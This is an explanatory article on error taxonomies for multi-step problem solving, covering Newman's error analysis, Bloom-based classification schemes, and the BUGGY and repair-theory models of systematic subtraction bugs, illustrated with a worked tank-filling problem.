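# Taxonomies of student-style errors in multi-step problem solving and their use in diagnosing reasoning failures

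## What an error taxonomy classifies

An error taxonomy is a set of named classes that teachers and researchers use to sort wrong solutions by what went wrong. Education researchers have drawn up taxonomies for arithmetic, algebra, computer programming and other subjects with multi-step problems. More recently, they have begun to apply them to large language models, which now solve many of the same problems. The purpose is to diagnose the cause of an error, because a student who knows the method but miscopies a digit needs different help from one who believes something false about the subject.

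A diagnosis usually has to start from a solution trace, which is the series of written or spoken steps a solver takes to reach an answer. For example, a school mathematics problem might describe a pipe that fills an empty tank in 3 hours and a drain that empties a full one in 6. The drain opens when the tank is half full, and the pipe keeps running. How long does the tank take to fill? The pipe fills the first half alone in 1.5 hours. It then adds 1/3 of a tank per hour while the drain removes 1/6, so the second half takes 1/2 ÷ (1/3 − 1/6) = 3 hours. The total filling time is 4.5 hours.

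### What a mark leaves out

A teacher who marks only the final answer gives full credit for 4.5 and none for 3.5, 3 or 1.5. The mark doesn't show how the solver reached the answer, whether right or wrong. The wrong answers may come from a careless division, a false belief or a forgotten formula, but all receive zero. A solver who simply averages 3 and 6 also gets 4.5 and receives full credit, although that calculation is irrelevant to the problem.

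Scoring an answer step by step can hide a mistake that many students share. *The Potential of Answer Classes in Large-scale Written Computer-Science Exams* (Lohr, Berges and colleagues, 2025) describes a university exam on artificial intelligence with 462 students and 41 tasks. The instructors wrote "answer classes" for it, which are groups of answers that share the same underlying idea. One problem asked students to list the next four points, or nodes, that various search algorithms would visit in a network. The first classes for this problem recorded whether each node was right, so graders could use them to compute a score but little else. The instructors then counted identical wrong answers and found that 89 of the 462 students had made the same mistake with greedy search, an algorithm that always moves to whichever available node looks closest to the goal. These students had considered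 only the neighbours of the node they had just visited.

The mix of errors matters too. *Sometimes It's Just Sloppiness* (2019) sorted the errors in 12,371 program submissions by 280 students into six categories: syntactic, conceptual, strategic, sloppiness, misinterpretation and domain knowledge. Sloppiness accounted for a large share. Apart from sloppiness, students had the most trouble with strategy, meaning working out how to solve the problem. A count of failed submissions would have combined the two kinds of error, even though a lesson on planning a program does little for a student who mistyped a variable name.

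A taxonomy provides a vocabulary for recording such differences. *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning* (Yang and Li, 2026) points out that existing collections of student work rarely note the mechanism behind a wrong answer. It also cites a 2013 study of middle-school science classes by Philip Sadler and colleagues, who found that teachers' ability to identify their students' likely misconceptions predicted learning gains better than knowledge of the correct answer alone.

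### Error, location and cause

A label on a wrong solution may describe the visible error, the step where it occurred, or its cause. People easily confuse the three because they seem to coincide in simple cases.

Suppose a solver handles the tank problem correctly up to the last division, then writes 1/2 ÷ 1/6 = 2 and adds 1.5 to get 3.5 hours. The visible error is a 2 where a 3 belongs, and its location is the division. The cause can't be determined from this line alone, because the solver may have lost concentration for a second or may never have learned to divide by a fraction. A second solver writes 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/4, correctly divides 1/2 by 1/4 to get 2, and also reports 3.5 hours. This solver reaches the same wrong answer through an error in the earlier subtraction.

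Labels for visible errors are the easiest to assign, and software can sometimes assign them. A compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, rejects faulty code with an error message, and researchers can count these messages. But one message can cover several distinct mistakes, so McCall and Kölling (2014), in *Meaningful Categorisation of Novice Programmer Errors*, examined the students' code by hand and classified the mistakes rather than the messages.

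Errors can be hard to locate because they propagate. The second solver made only one mistake, but every line after the subtraction differs from the model solution. Under the first-error rule, a coder (the person assigning the labels) classifies a solution by its earliest wrong step and treats what follows from that step as a consequence. Lohr and colleagues describe a case where the same reasoning made marking fairer. In earlier exams, students who began a search at the wrong node and then ran the algorithm perfectly received no points, because none of their nodes matched the sample solution. With a class for "wrong starting node, correct algorithm", graders could deduct points for the start and still credit the rest.

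The rule identifies only the first visible departure from a valid solution, so a solver who gets the subtraction wrong and then botches the division receives one label for two mistakes. It also works poorly for omissions. Someone who never thinks about the drain might write that the first half takes 1.5 hours, the second half takes another 1.5, and the total is 3. The arithmetic is right, and the earliest line a coder can object to is the one about the second half, but the solver probably made the mistake while reading the problem, before writing anything. When the error is in how a solver pictures the problem, the first visible sign of it can come well after the error itself.

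Causes are harder still, and Lohr and colleagues kept them out of the grading. Graders could use only criteria that they could observe and that left no room for interpretation. They could not use phrases such as "sloppy work" or "lack of understanding", which are only hypotheses without more information about the learner. The instructors discussed causes separately afterwards. For the 89 students with the greedy-search error, the course instructor suspected a lecture example that used a map of cities. A traveller rarely goes back to an earlier city to try another road, so students may have concluded that the algorithm doesn't either. For another 52 students, who went wrong on the A* algorithm, the experts guessed that they had read one arrow in the diagram backwards because the arrowheads were small. Both groups produced a wrong sequence of nodes, but if the guesses are right, one group needs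 a better lecture example and the other needs bigger arrows, which the instructors decided to draw in the next exam. Lohr and colleagues add that only further evidence, such as interviews with the students, could settle either guess.

### The Zehetmeier scheme and Bloom's taxonomy

Other researchers have defined error classes by cause from the start. Zehetmeier, Böttcher and colleagues (2015), in *Development of a Classification Scheme for Errors*, had noticed that their programming students made much the same errors every semester. They suspected a common set of underlying problems and wanted to tackle those instead of "observable symptoms". Their scheme is independent of topic, and they used it to classify errors from the literature as well as from their own courses. They assumed that each error stems from a deficiency in certain competencies, so that teachers can design one set of interventions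 for a whole class of errors. The same four researchers addressed those interventions in *A concept for interventions that address typical error classes in programming education* (2016).

For the competencies, they mainly used the revised Bloom's taxonomy. Benjamin Bloom and colleagues published the original in 1956 as a ranking of educational objectives, and Lorin Anderson, David Krathwohl and colleagues revised it in 2001. The revised version is a grid, which *On Requirements for Programming Exercises from an E-learning Perspective* (2009) lays out for programming courses. Its rows are four kinds of knowledge: factual, conceptual, procedural and metacognitive (knowledge about one's own thinking and learning). Its columns are six cognitive processes: remember, understand, apply, analyze, evaluate and create. In the tank problem, a solver has to remember what a rate is, understand that the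 pipe and the drain work against each other, apply the division of fractions, and analyze the filling into a phase without the drain and a phase with it. Bloom's grid describes what students should be able to do, so an error scheme can adapt it by describing what failure at each process looks like.

Yang and Li list the seven resulting classes. The list starts with the mental typo, continues with knowledge gap, misconception, wrong choice and structural blindness, and ends with quality gap and then lack of innovation. The order suggests that the last six correspond to Bloom's six processes. For example, a knowledge gap is a failure to remember, structural blindness a failure to analyze, and lack of innovation a failure to create. This pairing is an inference from the order of the list, but it makes sense of classes that otherwise look oddly assorted.

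The mental typo has no obvious place in the grid, and it fits poorly with the scheme's premise that every error stems from a missing competency. A solver who divides fractions well may still write 2 for 3. One could classify this error as metacognitive, on the grounds that the solver lacks the habit of checking. That is reasonable, but it stretches "competency" to cover ordinary lapses of attention.

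*Detecting Struggling Student Programmers using Proficiency Taxonomies* (2025) reports that Thompson and colleagues also had difficulty applying Bloom's taxonomy consistently to programming because teaching contexts vary. In the tank example, a student meeting such a problem for the first time has to analyze it, while a student who did twenty of them last week may only be remembering a pattern. The task is the same and the solution trace may be too, but the process depends on what the student has practised. An error class that refers to the failed process therefore also depends on the student's history.

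### Five kinds of wrong answer

Yang and Li dropped two of the seven classes, quality gap and lack of innovation, which describe work that is essentially correct but could be better, such as a needlessly clumsy program that gives the right output. The other five describe incorrect answers. A mental typo is a slip, a mistake in a step that the solver knows how to do. The "wrong choice" class covers wrong procedure choice, the selection of a method that does not apply. "Structural blindness" is the scheme's name for structural misframing, in which the solver represents the problem with the wrong parts or the wrong relations between them. The table applies the five classes to the tank, first with the 6-hour drain and then with a 12-hour drain.

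| Class | Definition, after Yang and Li | What the solver does | Hours, 6-hour drain | Hours, 12-hour drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (No error) | | Works with rates, in two phases | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Slip | Arithmetic or copying mistake in an otherwise correct solution | Takes 1/2 ÷ 1/6 as 2 | 3.5 | 3.5, unless the solver slips again |
| Knowledge gap | Missing definition, term or formula | Does not know that the pipe fills 1/3 of the tank per hour, and stops after the first half | 1.5 | 1.5 |
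| Misconception | Faulty mental model carried over from earlier experience, or absent concept | Subtracts times instead of rates | 3 | 6 |
| Wrong procedure choice | Wrong type of problem recognised, or wrong method selected | Averages the two times | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Structural blindness | Failure to distinguish the components and their interaction | Ignores the drain's effect on filling | 3 | 3 |

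The solver with the knowledge gap can still halve 3 hours, since that doesn't require understanding rates. Combining the pipe with the drain does, so this solver stops at 1.5 hours. The solver with the misconception does not feel stuck. This solver believes that times combine by subtraction, concludes that the pipe and drain together would fill a whole tank in 6 − 3 = 3 hours, takes half of that for the second half of the tank, and adds the first 1.5 hours to get 3. Such a belief may also lead the solver to add the times for two pipes that work together, and conclude that pipes taking 3 and 6 hours alone would take 9 hours together, longer than either takes alone. Related errors across different problems distinguish a misconception from a slip. When a faulty procedure is regular enough to predict a solver's answers to new problems, researchers call it a mal-rule or a bug.

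Checking the arithmetic doesn't reveal wrong procedure choice or structural misframing, because the calculations are correct. (3 + 6) ÷ 2 is 4.5, and 1.5 + 1.5 is 3. The solver who averages has used a method that suits a different question, such as the typical duration of two separate jobs. The solver who ignores the drain has used a method that would be valid for a tank without one.

The boundaries between classes are less firm than they look in the table. Yang and Li's definition of a misconception includes an "absent concept", which is hard to distinguish from the missing definition that counts as a knowledge gap. In one of their examples, a student is told that a standard deviation is 5 and gives the variance as the square root of 5, when it should be 5 squared. They label this a misconception because the student confused the two quantities, but a student who had memorised the formula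 the wrong way round would write the same line. Misconceptions are also hard to separate from wrong choices. When Yang and Li had separate language-model agents write errors for each class, errors meant for one of these two classes often fell into the other. In the tank problem, two students could both write 6 − 3, one because of a firm belief about how times combine, which is a misconception, and the other because the problem includes a drain and the student associates drains with subtraction, which is a wrong choice.

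### One answer, several causes

With the 6-hour drain, a student can get 3 by subtracting the times or by ignoring the drain, and 4.5 by solving the problem correctly or by averaging. A teacher who sees only the answer can't tell which method the student used.

The same thing happens in harder mathematics. Yang and Li print five wrong solutions to one problem, each written by a language model as an example of a different class. The problem is to integrate z² sin(1/z) around the unit circle and give the result as A times i, the imaginary unit. When the function is expanded in powers of z, only the coefficient of 1/z contributes to the integral. That coefficient is −1/6, and multiplying by 2π gives A = −π/3. The slip, a bad simplification of 2π/6, leads to −π/6. The structural error, a failure to account for how a change of variable reverses the direction around the circle, leads to π/3. The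 other three solutions all give 0. In the knowledge-gap example, the solver misses the fact that the function breaks down at the centre of the circle. In the misconception example, the solver thinks the constant term determines the integral. In the wrong-choice example, the solver replaces the sine with a rough approximation and so loses the 1/z term. Even here one could argue about the labels, since the solver with the supposed knowledge gap also actively assumes, falsely, that the function behaves well everywhere inside the circle.

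When many students gave the same answer, Lohr and colleagues treated it as a sign of a similar error pattern and a reason to investigate. That is a sensible starting point, but a shared answer is weak evidence of a single cause when different lines of reasoning can produce the same number. It is weakest in a multiple-choice test, where the grader may have only the ticked option.

Changing the numbers often helps to separate errors that led to the same answer. With the 12-hour drain, the tank gains 1/3 − 1/12 = 1/4 of its volume per hour in the second phase, so the correct total is 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 hours. Subtracting times now gives 6, averaging gives 7.5 and ignoring the drain still gives 3. The solver who slipped the first time will probably get this version right, and so will answer 3.5 both times, first incorrectly and then correctly. The four solvers, who gave only two different answers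 before, now give four. The direction of the change is also informative, because a slower drain should shorten the filling time, but the answers from subtracting times and averaging get longer.

A problem writer can work out in advance which numbers to avoid. Let the drain take d hours, with d greater than 3, since otherwise the tank never fills. The correct time is 1.5 + 3d/(2(d − 3)) hours. Subtracting times gives d/2, averaging gives (d + 3)/2, and ignoring the drain gives 3. Averaging gives the correct answer only when d = 6, which is also the only value at which subtracting times and ignoring the drain give the same answer. The original problem happened to use this value. A drain time of about 7.85 hours would also be a poor choice, because subtracting times then gives the correct answer. Changing the contour integral can separate its errors in the same way. With (z + 1)² in place of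 z², the correct value becomes 5π/3, and the three errors that used to give 0 now give 0, 4π and 2π.

This works only if the causes lead to different answers and the person setting the problem has thought of them beforehand. Suppose two solvers ignore the drain. One skimmed the problem and missed the sentence about it. The other read the sentence but believes that a pipe that can fill a tank in 3 hours will always do so, even with a drain open. Both answer 3 for every value of d, so changing the drain can't tell the two apart. A teacher would have to ask each of them what the drain does to the water level once it opens.

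## Classifying an error by the stage at which the solution broke down

In the mid-1970s M. Anne Newman, an Australian lecturer in reading education, devised a fixed set of requests to find out why a pupil got a written problem wrong. Newman assumed that every solver must complete five stages in order: reading the words, understanding them, choosing a mathematical method, carrying it out and writing the answer in an acceptable form. Failure at one stage keeps the solver from reaching the next. The error is therefore labelled by the earliest failed stage, which applies a first-error rule to stages of thinking rather than lines of writing.

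The table lists each stage with the interviewer's request and an example mistake from *Analyzing Children's Errors on Written Mathematical Tasks* (Clements, 1980).

| Stage | What the interviewer asks the pupil to do | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Read the question aloud | Reads "fifty-six minus forty" as "fifty-six minutes forty" and answers "96 hours" |
| Comprehension | Say what the question is asking | Asked what time John goes to bed, 15 minutes after Sam, answers "15" |
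| Transformation | Say how to find the answer | Shares 24 sweets among 12 children by multiplying 12 by 12 |
| Process skills | Show the working and talk through it | Works out the change from $2.00 as $1.93 instead of 93 cents |
| Encoding | Write down the answer | Writes "93" for 93 cents |

### The second attempt

Before making any of these requests, the interviewer asks the pupil to try the question again without help. A pupil who now gets it right still goes through all five requests, so the interviewer can judge whether carelessness or lack of motivation caused the original mistake. Newman kept these two causes outside the sequence because either can affect any stage.

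The procedure can distinguish the two solvers who ignored the drain in the tank problem, one because of skimming and the other because of a false belief. The first will probably notice the drain on the second attempt and get 4.5, so the interviewer records carelessness. The second will answer 3 again. This solver can read the problem aloud and say what it asks, but then describes a plan in which the second half of the tank fills as fast as the first, so the interviewer records a transformation error.

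A correct second attempt is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems, because a child who switches methods may hit on the right one without having had a secure method the first time. Clements admits that calling an error careless is "just another way of saying we don't know why" the pupil made it. In *Investigating Errors of Beginning Mathematicians*, Watson (1980) interviewed 15 Melbourne children aged six and seven, who often changed their method between the test and the interview, or halfway through a sum. In 51 cases, a child gave different wrong answers in the test and the interview. Watson therefore classified only errors made during the interview and attributed 4 of 90 to carelessness, whereas Newman's rule would have attributed 32% of the test errors to carelessness or motivation.

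Newman's interviewers also asked only about wrong answers. Clements and Ellerton (1995), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Pencil-and-Paper Tests for School Mathematics*, questioned 65 Year 8 pupils about their right answers too. On a multiple-choice question about the area of a trapezium, 24 pupils chose the correct option, but 9 of them had no grasp of the concepts. They resemble the solver who averages 3 and 6 to get 4.5 hours and whom the original procedure would have missed.

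### Where pupils broke down

In 1976 Newman tested 917 grade 6 pupils in Melbourne. She and a group of trainee teachers then interviewed 124 of the lowest scorers, for an average of two hours each. These pupils had made 3,002 errors on the test and repeated more than 70% of them in the interviews. Newman traced 47% of the errors to the first three stages, before the pupils reached any calculation, so more arithmetic practice would not have addressed the cause of those errors.

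Other researchers soon repeated the work with different pupils. Clements trained teachers to interview 542 children in grades 5 to 7, in most cases whole classes. P. C. Clarkson studied grade 6 pupils in Papua New Guinea, and *Implications of Newman Research for the Issue of What is Basic* (Ellerton and Clements, 1992) compares his results with those of four Asian studies. For *Newman Error Analysis* (1996), Ellerton and Clements gave matched tests in Malay and English to 206 Year 7 pupils in Malaysia and Australia. The table shows selected results as the percentage of errors at each stage.

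| Pupils interviewed | Errors | Reading | Comprehension | Transformation | Process skills | Encoding | Careless or unmotivated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 low achievers, grade 6, Melbourne (Newman) | 3,002 | 13 | 22 | 12 | 26 | 2 | 25 |
| 55 in grade 5, Melbourne | 637 | 8 | 14 | 27 | 27 | 2 | 22 |
| 280 in grade 7, Melbourne | 2,022 | 2 | 9 | 27 | 26 | 1 | 35 |
| 95 in grade 6, Papua New Guinea | 1,851 | 12 | 21 | 23 | 31 | 1 | 12 |
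| 31 in Year 7, Kuala Lumpur | 210 | 0 | 12 | 62 | 2 | 3 | 21 |
| 70 in Year 7, rural Malaysia | 780 | 4 | 28 | 42 | 3 | 5 | 18 |
| 33 in Year 7, Perth, working-class suburb | 350 | 1 | 12 | 51 | 14 | 1 | 20 |

Transformation accounts for 12% to 62% of errors, and for more than half in two of the classes. Part of this spread comes from differences in the questions. Only 16 of Newman's 40 items required pupils to choose a method, and on those 16 the share of transformation errors was 25%. Ellerton and Clements found the same effect within a single test. One question described a room of 20 children with 4 more girls than boys and asked for the number of boys, which is 8. Ninety per cent of the Malaysian pupils and 59% of the Australians got it wrong, and transformation accounted for 78% and 86% of their errors, respectively. On the plain subtraction 940 − 586, it accounted for 5% of the Malaysians'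 errors and none of the Australians'. Changing the mix of questions could therefore raise or lower the figure for the same class.

The share of errors due to reading is harder to estimate. Ellerton and Clements report that Newman and Clarkson attributed about 12% of errors to reading and that no other study attributed more than 2%. The second claim can't be right, since their own figure for rural Malaysia is 4% and Clements had earlier reported 8% for grade 5. Watson traced 18 of 80 errors by the weaker children to misread symbols. Much of the variation probably reflects which pupils the researchers chose. In a separate group of grade 7 pupils, Clements attributed 8% of low achievers' errors to reading but only 3% of average achievers', and Newman had interviewed only low achievers. Newman's definition of reading also covers only sounding out the words and symbols correctly, so a pupil who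 does that but misunderstands the question has made a comprehension error.

Older students' solutions break down at later stages. Clarkson found that only about 15% of errors in grades 10 and 11 began at one of the first three stages, compared with around half in most of the Melbourne studies of younger children.

### Radatz's classification by cause

Newman's labels show where a solver failed, but the reason may still be unclear. In 1979 the German mathematics educator Hendrik Radatz tried to classify the reasons by what had gone wrong in how the pupil processed information. Clements lists Radatz's five causes as difficulties with language, difficulties in obtaining spatial information, poor mastery of prerequisite facts and concepts, incorrect associations or rigid thinking, and the application of irrelevant rules or strategies.

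The last of these gives the choice of a wrong procedure its own class. The solver who averages the two times in the tank problem belongs in that class. The solver who ignores the drain is harder to classify. The error would fit under language difficulty if the solver misunderstood the sentence about the drain, and under rigid thinking if the solver had just done ten problems with a pipe and no drain. Radatz's list includes both possibilities but no procedure for choosing between them, whereas Newman's interview at least produces an answer.

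Radatz thought a definite classification and hierarchy of causes impossible, because the causes interact and different ways of solving a problem can lead to the same error. Clements replied that the interviews had produced a kind of data that earlier research lacked. That is a good argument for interviewing pupils, but it doesn't address mistakes that have two causes. Ford, Gillard and Pugh set causes aside and classify only the types of error in students' written solutions.

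### Whether solving runs through the stages in order

The hurdles imply that a solver finishes one stage before starting the next. D. P. Casey, a Melbourne mathematics teacher who extended Newman's scheme to multi-step problems, pointed out that solvers often return to earlier stages. For example, someone in the middle of a long calculation may reread the question to check that they haven't missed anything.

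Suppose a solver of the tank problem first assumes that the drain is open from the start. The tank then gains 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6 of its volume per hour and takes 6 hours to fill. This seems long, so the solver rereads the problem and sees that the drain opens only when the tank is half full. The solver then adds 1.5 hours for the first half to the 6 hours, forgetting that the 6 hours were for a whole tank, and answers 7.5 hours instead of 4.5.

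The solver's earliest failure was one of comprehension. The solver has since corrected the misreading, but kept the old plan and added a new piece to it. An interviewer who asks what the question means will now hear a correct account, and will classify the error as transformation, process skills or carelessness depending on how the solver explains the 6 hours. None of those labels records the misreading that led to the error.

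Newman's data can't show how often pupils work through the stages in a different order. The interviewers made their requests in the order of the stages and recorded the first failure, so they gave every error they classified a place in that sequence, whatever order the pupil had worked in. They also didn't check what the pupil could have done at later stages. Casey's interviewers checked this by helping each of 120 grade 7 pupils past an error, letting the pupil carry on and recording the next one. They found three or more errors behind 38% of the wrong answers, where Newman's rule would have recorded only one per answer.

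Some evidence counts more directly against treating the stages as separate hurdles. A few of Watson's children failed the reading request by misreading a symbol aloud, but then used the symbol correctly. Clements asked 126 grade 6 pupils to calculate 1 − 1/4 and also asked what fraction of a cake is left when Bill takes one of four equal parts. Fifty-seven got the calculation right and 98 got the cake question right. At a second school, where the two questions swapped positions, the figures were 55 and 96 out of 105. The cake question was much easier even though it requires more reading, comprehension and transformation. Clements interviewed six children who had answered only the cake question correctly and concluded that picturing the cake helped them. Understanding the situation apparently made the calculation easier, which is hard to reconcile with a model in which solvers either pass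 or fail each stage.

### Two kinds of error under one label

Newman's transformation stage covers everything between understanding the question and starting to calculate. The solver has to work out how the quantities relate and pick a method that suits those relations, so the label "transformation error" covers both misframing the problem's structure and choosing the wrong procedure.

The boy who shared 24 sweets among 12 children knew that he had to find each child's share, and he worked out that 12 goes into 24 twice. He then took this to mean that he had "two twelves", multiplied 12 by 12 and gave each child 144 sweets. Clements classifies this as a transformation error because the boy had not put together a correct sequence of steps.

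Ellerton and Clements give the same label to a different mistake by an 11-year-old Malaysian girl. In the problem, she had eaten a quarter of a pizza and her brother had eaten two-thirds, and she had to work out how much they had eaten altogether. The answer is 11/12, but she wrote "All". She correctly chose to add, but in her drawing she marked off a quarter, drew another line and labelled each of the resulting parts as a third. This could also be called a misconception about fractions, since she may not have known that thirds must be equal parts of the whole pizza. Either way, a lesson on when to add would not have helped her.

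The wording of the request adds to the difficulty, because "Tell me how you are going to find the answer" prompts the pupil to describe a method, and the interviewer has to infer how the pupil understands the problem. In the tank problem, the solver who averages the times and the solver who ignores the drain can both say that the question asks how long the tank takes to fill, and both then describe an unsuitable method. Newman's five requests don't include the further question about the water level that would distinguish the two solvers. Casey did divide transformation into "strategy selection" and "skills selection", but both concern choosing what to do, so neither isolates a misunderstanding of the problem.

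### The interview as a guide to teaching

Defenders of the method reply that critics expect too much theory from it. Ellerton and Clements write that Newman never intended the framework as a rigid model of how people solve problems, and that the framework isn't useless just because a solver may revisit stages. Watson thought that even when a teacher can't decide on a label, a note of what the child did and said is a firm basis for further help.

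Clements describes two grade 8 boys who both scored 22 out of 36 on the same test. One had made ten of his fourteen errors at the first three stages, while the other had made six in process skills and eight through carelessness. Their teacher would have had good reason to treat them differently, even if the stages are only approximate. But Clements learned little from the labels about the first boy, who had put three fractions in the wrong order. Clements recorded a comprehension error and discovered how little the boy understood only in a second conversation the next day. The boy could shade one-eighth of a rectangle but didn't know how to shade three-eighths.

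Wellenreuther (1986) was more sceptical. His *Zur Methodologie der 'Fehleranalyse' in der mathematikdidaktischen Forschung* argues that analysing errors by having pupils think aloud can't reveal causes and is of doubtful value for teaching. He wanted experiments and developmental studies instead. Clements reports one small experiment, by E. Chamberlain and P. Munro, with 26 matched pairs of children who had trouble with transformation. One child in each pair received ten hours of transformation training over ten weeks. The trained children then did significantly better on word problems, but a year later the difference was no longer statistically significant.

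A larger evaluation is harder to interpret. *A Revaluation of Newman's Error Analysis* (White, 2009) describes a programme in New South Wales where teachers put the five requests on classroom posters and used them in lessons. Of 1,213 struggling pupils, 56.6% reached a later stage on a word problem after ten weeks. White reports no comparison group, so some of them might have improved anyway. The evaluation also scored the stages from 1 to 5, with 6 for a correct solution, and averaged the scores. Averaging assumes that the stages are evenly spaced steps, which is a much stronger assumption than the one Ellerton and Clements defend.

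A teacher who has classified an error correctly may still have a lot to find out. Clements warns that two pupils prone to process-skills errors may need different lessons, and cites a study by P. Marriott in which 2,826 pupils had to work out 940 − 586 and gave 199 different wrong answers. The most common was 446, which a pupil gets by taking the smaller digit from the larger in every column.

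## Wrong procedures that solvers follow consistently

A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column will answer 33 to 52 − 25 and 57 to 81 − 38. A teacher who suspects this habit can predict the pupil's answers to new problems and then set those problems to check. In the 1970s John Seely Brown and Richard Burton, computer scientists at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman, built a program called BUGGY that makes such predictions for many faulty procedures.

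Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977) believed that children follow procedures well but often follow the wrong ones. Their paper, *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, describes a boy who, whenever a column added up to ten or more, wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the other one. For much of the school year, his teacher thought his errors were random. In a word problem that required adding 2975 miles and 1828 miles, he set out the addition correctly but got 3191 instead of 4803. The teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well. He made the same error in multiplication. In the first column of 68 × 46, he worked out that 8 × 6 is 48, then wrote 4 instead of 8.

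### Simulating a faulty procedure

BUGGY represents a skill as a network of procedures, each of which calls on simpler ones. Subtraction calls on a procedure for working through the columns, which calls on others for finding the difference between two digits and for borrowing. Borrowing adds ten to the top digit of the current column and subtracts one from the top digit of the next. The researchers stored an average of two or three faulty versions of each procedure alongside the correct one. To simulate a pupil, the program replaces one correct version with a faulty one and works through a set of problems.

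To diagnose a pupil's fault from their answers, the program simulates each fault on the test that the pupil took and looks for the one that reproduces those answers, including the correct ones. The table shows why diagnosis needs more than one problem.

| Procedure | 87 − 35 | 81 − 36 | 81 − 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52 | 45 | 43 |
| Take the smaller digit from the larger | 52 | 55 | 57 |
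| Borrow without reducing the next column | 52 | 55 | 53 |

In 81 − 36, one pupil subtracts the smaller units digit from the larger, working out 6 − 1. Another borrows to make 11 − 6 but doesn't reduce the 8 in the tens column. Both write 5 in the units column, then work out 8 − 3 in the tens column and answer 55 instead of 45. Their units digits match only because 6 and 1 differ by 5. In 81 − 38 the units digits differ by 7, so the first pupil writes 7 in the units column and the second writes 3. Neither fault affects 87 − 35, which needs no borrowing.

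Brown and Burton also turned BUGGY into a game in which teachers had to diagnose a simulated pupil. One team saw that the pupil answered 13 for 17 + 5, tried some similar sums and decided that the pupil was adding the carried digit to the units digit. That explains the 3, since 7 + 5 is 12 and 1 + 2 is 3. But when the program tested the team on 21 + 39, the pupil's answer was 15, not the 51 that their theory predicted. They then tried 51 + 1707 and got 21. All the answers fit a pupil who adds up every digit. The team had gone wrong by choosing test problems that resembled the first example.

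Burton later wrote DEBUGGY to diagnose real pupils automatically. According to Orey's *Error Patterns* (1987), its library held 110 single bugs and 20 combinations, which researchers had found by examining the subtraction tests of 1,325 pupils. Pupils can have several bugs at once, and 110 bugs make 5,995 possible pairs and 215,820 possible triples. Trying them all would be slow, so DEBUGGY used particular types of error to identify likely bugs and then gathered evidence for each. It rated each pupil as consistent, fairly consistent or inconsistent by how many of the pupil's answers the best diagnosis matched.

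*Rules and Principles in Cognitive Diagnosis* (Langley, Wogulis and Ohlsson, 1989) reproduces counts of the most common subtraction bugs. The table gives six of them.

| Bug | Example | Correct answer | Times found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the smaller digit from the larger | 81 − 38 = 57 | 43 | 124 |
| Reduces nothing when the next digit is zero | 404 − 187 = 227 | 217 | 67 |
| Skips over a zero and borrows from the digit beyond it | 904 − 237 = 577 | 667 | 51 |
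| Writes the bottom digit when the top digit is zero | 50 − 23 = 33 | 27 | 40 |
| Borrows without reducing the next column | 62 − 44 = 28 | 18 | 22 |
| Changes a zero to nine but borrows from nothing further left | 306 − 187 = 219 | 119 | 15 |

Four of the six involve a zero. A teacher could say that several of these pupils cannot borrow from zero, and that would predict which problems they get wrong. VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, points out that a bug also predicts the exact wrong answers. For example, a pupil who skips over zeros should answer 98 to 305 − 117, where the correct answer is 188. An answer of 198 would also be wrong, but it would not fit the diagnosis.

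### Repair theory

A bug library lists known bugs but doesn't explain why pupils develop those bugs and not others. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) proposed that a bug usually arises when a pupil who has learned only part of a procedure gets stuck and improvises. They call the point where the pupil can't carry out the next step an impasse, and the improvised way past it a repair.

Suppose a pupil who hasn't learned to borrow tries to work out 81 − 38 and gets stuck at 1 − 8. The table shows four possible repairs.

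| Repair | What the pupil does | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | Leaves the column blank and goes on to the next | 5 in the tens column, nothing in the units |
| Quit | Abandons the problem | None |
| Swap | Works out 8 − 1 | 57 |
| Go back to counting | Reasons that taking 8 things from 1 leaves none | 50 |

Researchers have observed all four bugs, and the swap produces the most common one in the library. A pupil who borrows without reducing the next column, by contrast, never gets stuck and so has nothing to repair. Of the two pupils who answered 55 to 81 − 36, one may therefore have got stuck and found a way round it, while the other probably noticed nothing wrong. In Brown and VanLehn's model of subtraction, only two of the nine rules can be left out without ever causing an impasse.

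Brown and VanLehn also wanted their theory to exclude procedures that experienced diagnosticians thought no child would ever use, because a theory that allowed any omission and any repair would fit every wrong answer and explain very little. One such procedure borrows correctly from a zero but fails to borrow from any other digit, and gives 2787 for 3075 − 1298. Pupils learn ordinary borrowing first, so they are unlikely to forget it and remember the special case. The theory therefore excludes procedures that omit a general rule but keep its special case.

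The theory also includes "critics", checks that make a pupil reject a repair. One critic forbids a blank in the middle of an answer. This excludes a procedure that nobody has observed, in which the pupil reduces the next column and then leaves the current one blank, but it also excludes leaving a blank instead of borrowing, which some children do. Brown and VanLehn suggest that children learn this critic only after seeing enough worked examples, but the theory does not explain when that happens.

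The theory's most demanding assumption is that the choice of repair doesn't depend on how the procedure came to be incomplete. If "swap" is available at one impasse, it must be available at all of them unless a critic or a basic requirement of the step rules it out. Adding a repair to explain one bug therefore adds many other predictions, some of which may be wrong.

The theory generated 33 procedures. In September 1979, 16 of them were known bugs, and by December, 21 were. Of the other 12, one was correct subtraction, one was a procedure that the experts considered absurd, and ten were bugs that nobody had yet seen. Most of the theory's predictions were therefore good, but it explained less than a quarter of the 89 bugs then in the library. Brown and VanLehn could raise the number of bugs explained to 43 by letting nine conditions, such as a zero in the top row, interrupt the procedure and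 trigger a repair. They left this out of the theory because they had chosen the conditions to fit the data.

They also expected some bugs to be more common than others. If impasses and repairs are independent, a bug's frequency should be roughly the probability of its impasse multiplied by the probability of its repair. They had the impression that skipping, swapping and moving to the next column on the left were the most common repairs at various impasses, but only about a dozen bugs occurred often enough to compare reliably.

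### When one bug turns into another

On this account, the gap in the pupil's knowledge persists, but the pupil may repair the same impasse differently on different days, or even during a single test. Brown and VanLehn called the change from one bug to another "bug migration" and predicted that the two bugs would be different repairs of the same impasse. They write that they at first disbelieved data suggesting such changes, because they had assumed that a bug in a child's procedure would be as permanent as one in a computer program.

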